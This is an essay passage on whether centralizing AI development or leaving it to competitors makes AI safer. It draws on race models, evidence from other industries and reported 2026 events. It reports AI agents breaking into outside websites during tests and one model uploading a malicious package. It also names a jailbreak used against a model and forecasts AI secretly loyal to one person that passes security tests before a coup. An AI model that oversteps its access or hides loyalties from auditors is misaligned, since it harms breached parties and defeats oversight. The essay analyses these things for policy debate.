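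Suppose an AI company with no competitors sells the same service at the same price to 10 hospitals and 10 students, and the students already pay the most they would for it. A new safeguard would cost the company $10 per customer. It is worth $50 to each hospital and $5 to each student, or $27.50 on average, so society would gain from it. But the company can raise its price by only $5 without losing the students, so it doesn't add the safeguard. If the safeguard were instead worth $15 to each student and nothing to the hospitals, the company would add it, even though it would be worth only $7.50 on average.

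*Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency* (Sibly, 2003) describes a case in which a monopolist tends to supply too little quality. People like high water pressure in case of a fire, but they don't use more water because of it, so the water company gains little by providing it. Protection against rare AI disasters seems similar. Customers may be glad that a model won't help terrorists, but they won't use it more for that reason.

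Competition can correct this when buyers notice quality. In *Quality Overprovision in Cable Television Markets*, Crawford, Shcherbakov and Shum (2019) estimated that competition from satellite companies led American cable companies to offer 23% to 55% more quality than was best for society between 1997 and 2006. Without it, the cable companies would have cut quality instead.

Buyers who are unsure about quality reward it less. In *Price Versus Quantity*, Metrick and Zeckhauser (1999) found that the better carmakers and mutual funds sold more than their competitors but didn't charge more. If AI customers behave the same way, a safer developer would have to earn back its safety spending by winning customers from less safe competitors, which a monopolist can't do.

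### Races for a single prize

Models of AI races usually leave out customers and assume that whoever finishes first gains an enormous prize. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's safety level is also the probability that the AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster.

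The teams also feel some enmity, *e*, toward one another. At 0 they don't mind who wins, and at 1 they think a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, and there are *n* teams, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(*en*)

or zero if μ is at least *en*. When μ and *e* are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows how capable the others are, it rises to 67% and 83%, because a leader with a close competitor has to cut safety to stay ahead.

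These results depend on strong rivalry and on cutting corners being a good way to win. With two teams, no knowledge of capabilities and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is zero. Adding teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 10 and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

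Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding firms makes a race more dangerous, because each firm shifts resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

The number of firms also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer or more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if a government had already reduced the industry to two or three developers.

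Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives numbers for a race in which each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety and chooses how much to spend on building more capable models. Slower progress gives safety research more time. The model asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard, or accumulated danger, before a lab will accept it. If a common rule sets everyone's pace, the answer is δ, the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab, it is

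*N*δ + κ(*N* − 1)π

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first part is more than δ because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second part comes from the prize. With three labs, δ at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the total is 8.25% a month, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

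| | Months from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms all human experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 69 | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 15 | 81% |

These figures aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance with three labs were 25% instead, a common rule would cut it to about 4%. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, so customers in it can't reward a safer lab.

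The comparison between the rows is more useful than the percentages. Going from three labs to two helps much less than a rule that binds all three. If *N* is 1, the formula gives δ, the same as under the common rule, so in this model a single project would reduce racing no more than a well-enforced rule for several labs. That supports Hadshar and Davidson's view that regulation could restrain racing without a merger, although enforcing the rule might be difficult.

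Requiring more safety spending also reduces risk less when labs can respond by speeding up. If every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also move faster. Adding a common speed limit would lower it to about 4%.

### Watching and responding to competitors

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* make one choice each, while the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed at any time. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader has reason to pause, and both firms can then advance at the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. If the danger is in between, either outcome can last.

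Competition may therefore be least safe when companies underestimate the danger. Convincing evidence of a serious risk could slow a race even if the law and the number of firms stayed the same.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide new capabilities, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about competitors increases the danger. Both can be true because a team that makes only one choice, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that can respond to each other can use it to catch someone who breaks a truce. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the present situation because AI developers release models repeatedly. Armstrong and colleagues' model might fit better if a single system were about to decide the race.

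Gan finds that complete openness would slow the race as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability research immediately, no lab could get ahead by working faster, and each lab's research would advance every lab's capabilities and the dangers that come with them. Supporters of open models can use this argument, but publishing a finished model's weights isn't enough to have this effect. Labs would still get a head start by delaying publication or keeping some research private, and foreign competitors not included in Gan's model could use whatever the labs published.

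Competition can also make companies wait too long. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it first. If releasing first brings a large advantage, both may release too early. But if their systems are likely to share the same flaws and testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to try its system on the public. In the model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system, which a developer can't do after publishing the system's weights.

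Some experiments have also tested how people behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game, in which a safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and costs money, while an unsafe one moves them forward by 1.5 and raises the chance that they lose everything they have earned. The loss doesn't affect anyone else, so the game can't show how people behave when outsiders bear the risk.

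### Evidence from other industries

The most convincing studies compare outcomes before and after a rule change. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper studied a 2006 reform that let patients in England choose their hospital, while the government fixed treatment prices. Deaths after heart attacks fell more where several hospitals were close enough to compete. A market that was 10% less concentrated had about 3% fewer of these deaths. Ambulances usually take heart attack patients to a nearby hospital, so the result is unlikely to come from healthier patients choosing better hospitals. But the reform introduced choice and fixed prices at about the same time, so the study couldn't fully separate their effects.

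Competition had the opposite effect in England in the 1990s, according to *Competition and Quality* (2008) by Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage. At that time, hospitals negotiated prices with the health authorities and doctors who bought care for patients. These buyers could see waiting times but knew little about death rates. Where hospitals faced more competition, waiting times fell and more heart attack patients died. Hospitals seem to have shortened waits by letting the quality of care that buyers couldn't see get worse.

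Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compared American nuclear reactors before and after price-regulated utilities sold about half of them to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Safety improved and the reactors produced more electricity, although some officials had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. A fault that shuts down a reactor costs its owner revenue, so the owners had a reason to prevent faults. Meltdowns are too rare for Hausman to have measured their risk directly, so she used more common problems, such as fires and unplanned shutdowns. Government inspectors also continued to supervise every reactor.

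Studies that compare markets with different amounts of competition are less conclusive, because the markets may differ in other ways. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues, examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, although other people would breathe the pollution. Garages with more competitors passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

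In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found something similar as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. Where Fitch had a larger share of the market, the older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for their own ratings, so agencies have a reason to please them. But in 2015, Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found no such effect after allowing for differences between industries.

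Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. This suggests that competition could reduce safety by cutting profits, but Rose measured profits rather than competition. Accident rates also kept falling after the government let airlines compete on price in 1978.

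Economists disagree most about banks. Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that a bank with market power has a valuable business to lose, so it takes fewer risks. He found that such banks held more capital and that large uninsured depositors accepted lower interest from them. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló replied in 2005 with a model in which banks with market power charge more for loans, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects. In 2010, David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two effects. In their model, adding competitors to a monopoly can make banks safer at first, because borrowers pay less and default less often. Beyond some point, more competitors make banks more likely to fail, because their profits become too small to cover their losses. If AI developers behaved similarly, having several might be safer than having one or twenty.

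### Who notices the danger and who pays for it

The table leaves out airlines and banks, where the evidence on competition itself is less clear.

| Industry | What buyers noticed or wanted | Who bore the harm | Prices | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals after 2006 | Quality, at least partly | The patient | Fixed by the government | Fewer deaths |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Short waits, but not death rates | The patient | Negotiated | More deaths |
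| Nuclear plants | A steady electricity supply | The owner for small faults, the public for a meltdown | Freed from regulation | Fewer small faults |
| Emissions tests | A pass | The public | Restricted | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | A high rating | Investors | Set by the agencies | More lenient ratings in one study, no effect in another |

Fixed prices can help safety because companies then have to compete on quality, though only if buyers want the kind of quality that protects people. But AI companies set their own prices, so a developer can win customers by cutting costs such as safety research and charging less.

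AI customers notice some dangers and not others. A company whose AI agent deletes its files or leaks its data has a strong reason to switch suppliers, so competition should reward developers for preventing such failures. But while customers notice when they are wrongly refused help, nobody notices when a justified refusal prevents a pandemic. In this respect, AI safeguards against misuse look more like emissions tests than hospital care. More competition could therefore increase spending on reliability and reduce spending on preventing misuse, and these opposite changes wouldn't be visible in a single figure for "safety spending".

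A monopolist would not necessarily protect outsiders better than competing companies would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have too little incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace. That is true with or without competitors. The race models leave this problem out because they assume that a catastrophe also ruins the companies. They therefore fit loss of control over AI better than an attack that kills thousands of people and leaves the developer in business.

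Liability can give companies a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It would not spend $2 billion to remove the risk, although society would gain a net $8 billion if it did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests requiring frontier developers to carry insurance, so that insurers would insist on minimum precautions. No insurer could easily pay $1 trillion either, so the most an insurer could lose would have to be large enough to make it careful.

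Making a company pay for all the harm it causes isn't ideal either if it receives only part of the benefit. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist would choose the best release date for society if the share of the harm it paid for equaled its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and consumers. If consumers gain $40 for every $10 of profit, the company should pay for a fifth of the harm. If they gain only $10, it should pay for half. Competition gives companies a further reason to release early, which this rule doesn't correct.

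### Reputation, ratings and auditors

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers can also compete to be safer, which it calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few people have done this, and that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that this approach works best for a leading company, though staying ahead also speeds up the field. He accepts that companies face commercial pressure to cut safety.

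His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Hiring could still matter, because people who work in AI can judge safety practices that customers never see. Researchers could test this by checking whether job applicants favor a company after it adopts a costly safeguard, and whether its competitors then copy it.

Independent ratings could help customers judge too. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded seven developers in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and DeepSeek, each got an F. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. These companies sell similar products, so competition alone can't explain the differences. The low grades for controlling superhuman AI fit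 the idea that companies neglect dangers customers don't notice, though the index reflects its reviewers' judgment and doesn't measure spending.

Who pays the auditors will matter. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks each company to have an outside auditor or evaluator. According to Gan, the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the results. If developers can choose among competing auditors and dismiss the strict ones, AI audits could become lenient, as emissions tests did. A public agency could assign the auditors instead.

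Competition law may also discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety because, according to Lawfare, they fear antitrust investigations if they do. Governments have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to slow down, since the agreement could also protect their profits. A public rule that limited the speed of AI development but not prices would carry less of that risk than a private agreement.

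### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the post, said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

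In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the company could make up much of the lost time. Both assessments can be right, since a delay can shrink a company's lead considerably and still barely slow the field.

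Lifland expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer is not allowed to use a new model to help build better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up by Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
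| 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are uncertain median estimates from the group's own model.

The delay is evidence against the simplest view of the race, in which competition keeps every company from slowing down. It doesn't show that competition makes companies safer, because Anthropic might have waited much longer without competitors. Waiting may also be easier for a company with some of the best models than for one that has fallen behind.

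The response of Anthropic's competitors will be more informative. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm makes a credible commitment to safety. In Gan's model, if one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

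### Evidence that would strengthen either case

Developers publish few comparable figures on safety spending, so nobody can yet repeat Hausman's kind of study for AI. If regulators required companies to report how many people and how much computing power they devoted to each kind of safety work, researchers could see how that work changed after a competitor suddenly released a better model. A developer can't easily control when a competitor does this, so a change in its own testing soon afterward would probably be a response to competition.

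If developers regularly shortened their tests or moved staff away from safety after such releases, opponents of centralization should become more willing to accept common limits on speed, especially if the cuts fell on work to prevent pandemics or loss of control. If testing stayed the same or increased, or if companies with poor safety ratings lost customers and job applicants, supporters of centralization should rely less on the argument about racing.

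Neither result alone would be a reason to prefer a single project. Someone who wants a single project to prevent racing between developers should also show that governments could not enforce a common rule on several of them. Someone who trusts competition should explain why a developer would spend money to protect people who will never be its customers.

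## Case evidence on how governments and companies have used control over AI

Supporters and opponents of centralization both rely on predictions about how people would behave if they controlled the most capable AI. By late 2026, they could compare those predictions with some actual conduct. The US government had forced two models off the market and delayed a third, and several companies had let AI agents break into other people's computers.

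A case can show that a failure or an abuse is possible, and how it happened, but not how often to expect it. A regulator that gets two out of two decisions wrong could still have a long-run error rate as low as 22%, because a regulator with that rate has a 5% chance of making two mistakes in a row. The known cases are also a skewed sample, since a model that officials examined and approved rarely makes the news. Cases are more useful for refuting sweeping claims, such as the claim that governments are too slow to stop a release.

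Five measures of performance matter most to this dispute:

- accuracy, or whether decisions stop dangerous models and let harmless ones through
- speed
- transparency, or whether outsiders can see the rules and the reasons for each decision
- correction, or whether anyone can find and reverse mistakes
- unrelated ends, or whether the people in control use it to punish critics, reward friends or gain something else

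Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe will probably care most about accuracy and speed, while someone who mainly fears tyranny will care more about the other three.

### The US government's interventions

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order said it created no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that it couldn't have created one, because a licensing requirement would have needed a new law or an existing legal power that the order didn't invoke.

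Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards and was meant for the public. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company cut off every customer.

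Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and didn't explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The method was mainly to ask Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

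The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials had already let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 the week before. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it trained a new filter that, more than 99% of the time, blocks the technique Amazon reported. It also promised to let the government test its future models before release.

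On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved organizations at the White House's request. It had not planned to restrict the model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default". The government cleared a broad release on July 8.

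In early August the administration reportedly finished the testing framework that the June order had called for, but it refused to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is liberal, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same conclusion in June.

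On September 29 Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the accord, which Gan described as voluntary and without penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already taking some of its steps or had promised to. Besides hiring the outside auditor, each company is supposed to maintain internal controls and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump also said about ten people would oversee the effort. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

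### Scoring the government

| Measure | What is publicly known | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor, and the government hasn't published its evidence | Too secret to judge |
| Speed | The government intervened ten days after the June order, lifted the controls after 18 days and cleared GPT-5.6 after 12 | Good |
| Transparency | Anthropic got no detailed written reasons, and the framework is secret | Poor |
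| Correction | The government lifted the controls after private talks | Quick, but at its own discretion |
| Unrelated ends | The government had a separate quarrel with Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it influenced the decision | Too secret to judge |

The new filter doesn't show whether the export controls were justified. Anthropic may have closed a dangerous gap, or officials may have overreacted to a harmless one and the filter gave them a way to back down. Researchers could find out by trying the reported technique on the other models that were public in June. If GPT-5.5 found the same flaws just as easily, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security.

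The controls were badly matched to the danger because an American can jailbreak a model as easily as a foreigner can. The ban stopped American hackers only because Anthropic couldn't separate its customers by nationality.

Anthropic also pointed out that no company can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule against any jailbreak would stop every release. The government cleared GPT-5.6 less than a month after it acted against Fable 5, so it must tolerate some jailbreaks. Without the framework, outsiders don't know how many it allows or how serious they can be.

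Officials moved quickly, but Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that they had done no preparatory work and hired none of the necessary experts. PYMNTS quotes him as calling the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Someone who thinks missing a real danger is far worse than a false alarm might still consider 18 days without Fable 5 a reasonable precaution.

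Suspicion about the government's motives comes from its quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. But the government restricted OpenAI's model too, even though OpenAI had agreed to work with the Defense Department on classified systems. That counts against the simplest theory, that officials were only punishing an enemy. Even the Center for American Progress, which accuses the administration of a long history of retaliation, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

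The center is more worried about what secret rules would allow. For example, officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" and give it early access to new models before an election, while excluding the Democratic National Committee, without anyone finding out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly fears that a government able to block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which might be reasonable at first but later restrict speech.

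These events aren't a fair test of Amodei's licensing proposal, which would have a basis in law and limited grounds for blocking a model. Anthropic made this point in its June statement, saying it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. An opponent of licensing can reply that officials would still run the system, and that these officials bypassed their promise not to require licensing within ten days of making it. How much a statute would restrain them is a factual question, and the history of other regulators is better evidence on it than the events of one summer.

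### Companies that lost control of their agents

In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) collects several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on computers by themselves. In June, one agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. In July, others hacked Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open AI models. Agents also accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered these last intrusions, which OpenAI hadn't noticed, and OpenAI confirmed them in late September.

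OpenAI learned about the Australian break-in in August and told the Australian government through a public mailbox on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. Days after notifying the government, it published a list of incidents that left out the break-in. It admitted to a new intrusion on September 20, weeks after announcing new safeguards.

OpenAI employees warned management months before the Hugging Face hack that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests, according to a New York Times report that Görgen cites. Managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the company now faces a class-action lawsuit over the hack.

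Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July 30 and September 9, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5, one of the models the government had withdrawn in June, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic found that the models had recklessly ignored signs that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

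Of the five measures, the companies did badly on preventing mistakes, and OpenAI also did badly on finding and disclosing them. Anthropic was more open, since it published an analysis that reflected poorly on its own models. But companies chose what to reveal and when, so nobody knows how many incidents remain secret. The same problem makes it hard to judge the government.

The incidents also show a gap in any policy that controls only the release of models, because a model can break out during tests that take place before anyone applies to release it. Licensing would have to cover testing as well. The September accord at least calls for controls during development, but its obvious weakness is that, as Görgen points out, no public authority receives the auditors' reports.

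All these companies keep their best weights private or have the means to, so the incidents weaken the claim that a few expert developers can be trusted to contain dangerous systems, but they don't show that open release would be safer. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had a company to contact and sue. If an agent running on downloaded weights had done the same, investigators might never have found its operator.

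### The European Union's slower response

The European Union already had a law that might apply. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

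The Commission took about five months after the Hugging Face hack to get close to a formal investigation, while the US Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in an evening. But anyone can read the AI Act, and a company can challenge a fine in court. Some lawyers already argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like these. If they are right, the Commission may have no power over such tests.

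The contrast suggests that governments may have to give up some speed to be transparent and correctable, though two cases can't establish a general rule. A law could provide both speed and these safeguards by allowing an immediate ban that expires after, say, 30 days unless officials publish their reasons and a judge agrees. The Center for American Progress proposes something similar, with a temporary power to restrict models, mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

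### A regulator that also promoted its industry

Nuclear power is an older, better-documented case. In 1954, Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC also built the country's nuclear weapons.

The AEC's two roles came into conflict. A new environmental law took effect in January 1970, but the AEC's rules kept many environmental questions out of hearings announced before March 1971. Even after that, licensing boards didn't have to consider environmental harm independently unless someone at the hearing raised it. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of the law.

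The safety of the reactors themselves was also in doubt. J. Samuel Walker and Thomas Wellock's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (2010) describes small-scale tests in Idaho that suggested emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. The AEC set interim standards, but experts from its own laboratories questioned those standards at long public hearings in 1972 and 1973. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

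In both disputes, outsiders could challenge the AEC because it had published its rules and had to hold hearings. They could not have challenged an unpublished framework in the same way. The case also shows that correction can be slow, since the AEC kept both roles for twenty years.

Separating the roles helped less than its supporters might have hoped, because a regulator can become too close to an industry even without an official duty to promote it. After a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission investigated and found that the new agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

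The US government now both promotes AI and restrains it. On the day he signed the September accord, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. People who fear that a single AGI project would neglect safety can point to the Atomic Energy Commission, because the project's leaders would be judging a system they were also racing to build.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled coups

Nobody has yet used AI to seize a country, so people who fear this have to rely on forecasts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could help a small group take power, even in an established democracy.

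Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order or go on strike. A leader with robot soldiers and automated offices would have much less to fear from refusals and strikes.

Second, the head of an AI company could build systems that seem to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to one person. The company's AI workforce could build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on, without anyone else knowing. Military robots with this loyalty might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army deployed them.

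Third, a few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They could use superhuman planning, persuasion and hacking to gain power gradually until they were ready for a coup. This danger is one reason Hadshar and Davidson oppose a single project.

To reduce these dangers, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to look for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to supervise projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. The September accord provides for auditors, but they report to a committee of the company's own board. If the chief executive had planted a secret loyalty, auditors would need a way to report it to someone outside the company.

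In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) is less sure that rulers can do without human helpers. He explains that dictators often appoint loyal fools because able subordinates might overthrow them. AI could help by watching subordinates more closely or replacing them. But Gunitsky begins with a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a king merges himself with his whole city so that nobody is left to betray him, and his own dreams then conspire against him. A real ruler whose AI systems had goals of their own might have a similar problem.

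*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by an author who posts as nonplus, estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and the ranges around it are wide.

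The 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and can be reliably controlled, so it is too high for anyone who doubts either assumption. If someone gives superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving this century, and reliable control a 60% chance if it does, then these routes contribute 0.7 × 0.6 × 23%, or about 10%. The futures that the estimate leaves out might add some risk.

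Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the 23%. The two largest routes are an autocracy getting ahead of democratic countries in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve a company's leader alone add up to only about 8%, because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and stop it. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is more worried about companies, because the leading one could gain unprecedented power if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Armed forces might also come to depend on AI for their defense, which would make it hard for a government to restrain its supplier.

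The two largest routes support opposite policies. People who mainly fear an autocracy overtaking the democracies have a reason to pool Western computing power in one project, while those who mainly fear an alliance between a president and an AI company have a reason to keep the two apart. The latter group may be uneasy that Anthropic promised closer cooperation with the White House to get Fable 5 back.

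The 23% also can't be put straight into the break-even sum, because it estimates the total risk, while the sum uses the change in risk that a policy would cause. Two people could both accept 23% and still disagree about whether a single project would raise it to 30% or lower it to 20%. Some of those small groups might also rule kindly, but that wouldn't satisfy anyone who objects to domination itself.

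### One event, two lessons

People on opposite sides have drawn opposite lessons from the same events.

| Event | Read as proof that more control is needed | Read as proof that control is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The withdrawal of Fable 5 | Officials can stop a risky model within hours | Officials can stop any model without giving reasons |
| The break-ins by AI agents | Companies can't police themselves | The few companies that would keep control can't contain their own systems |
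| Anthropic's refusal of military uses | A private company shouldn't overrule an elected government | Independent companies can refuse a government that wants to spy on people |

LawAI, a legal research group, takes the first view of the break-ins. Its director of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, says they prove that voluntary reports are not enough and that the law should require companies to report incidents. Many opponents of centralization could accept this modest form of control, because it doesn't reduce the number of developers.

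The first reading of the Fable 5 episode is about speed and the second is about transparency, so both can be correct. How much transparency to give up for a faster response is partly a question of values, and more cases like this one wouldn't settle it.

Some conduct would be harder for both sides to cite as support for their views. If the government published its framework, gave written reasons and lifted a restriction when a court told it to, opponents of licensing should fear licensing less. They should be even more reassured if officials blocked a model made by a company close to the president. Supporters should lose confidence in licensing if restrictions fell mainly on the president's critics while similar models from friendlier companies were approved, or if approval depended on a model's political output.

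People who want to leave safety to competing developers should reconsider if outsiders keep finding break-ins that the companies missed, or if the companies keep reporting break-ins weeks late. Supporters of stricter control would have a weaker case for taking decisions about testing away from the companies if the companies started to find nearly all break-ins first, report them within days and let independent investigators see the records.

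## Studies of experts who disagree about AI risk

Experts disagree greatly about how dangerous AI is, and several groups of researchers have tried to find out why. Their results could help show how much of the dispute over centralizing AI is about facts, but only if their methods could have detected a disagreement about values.

### Eight weeks of argument

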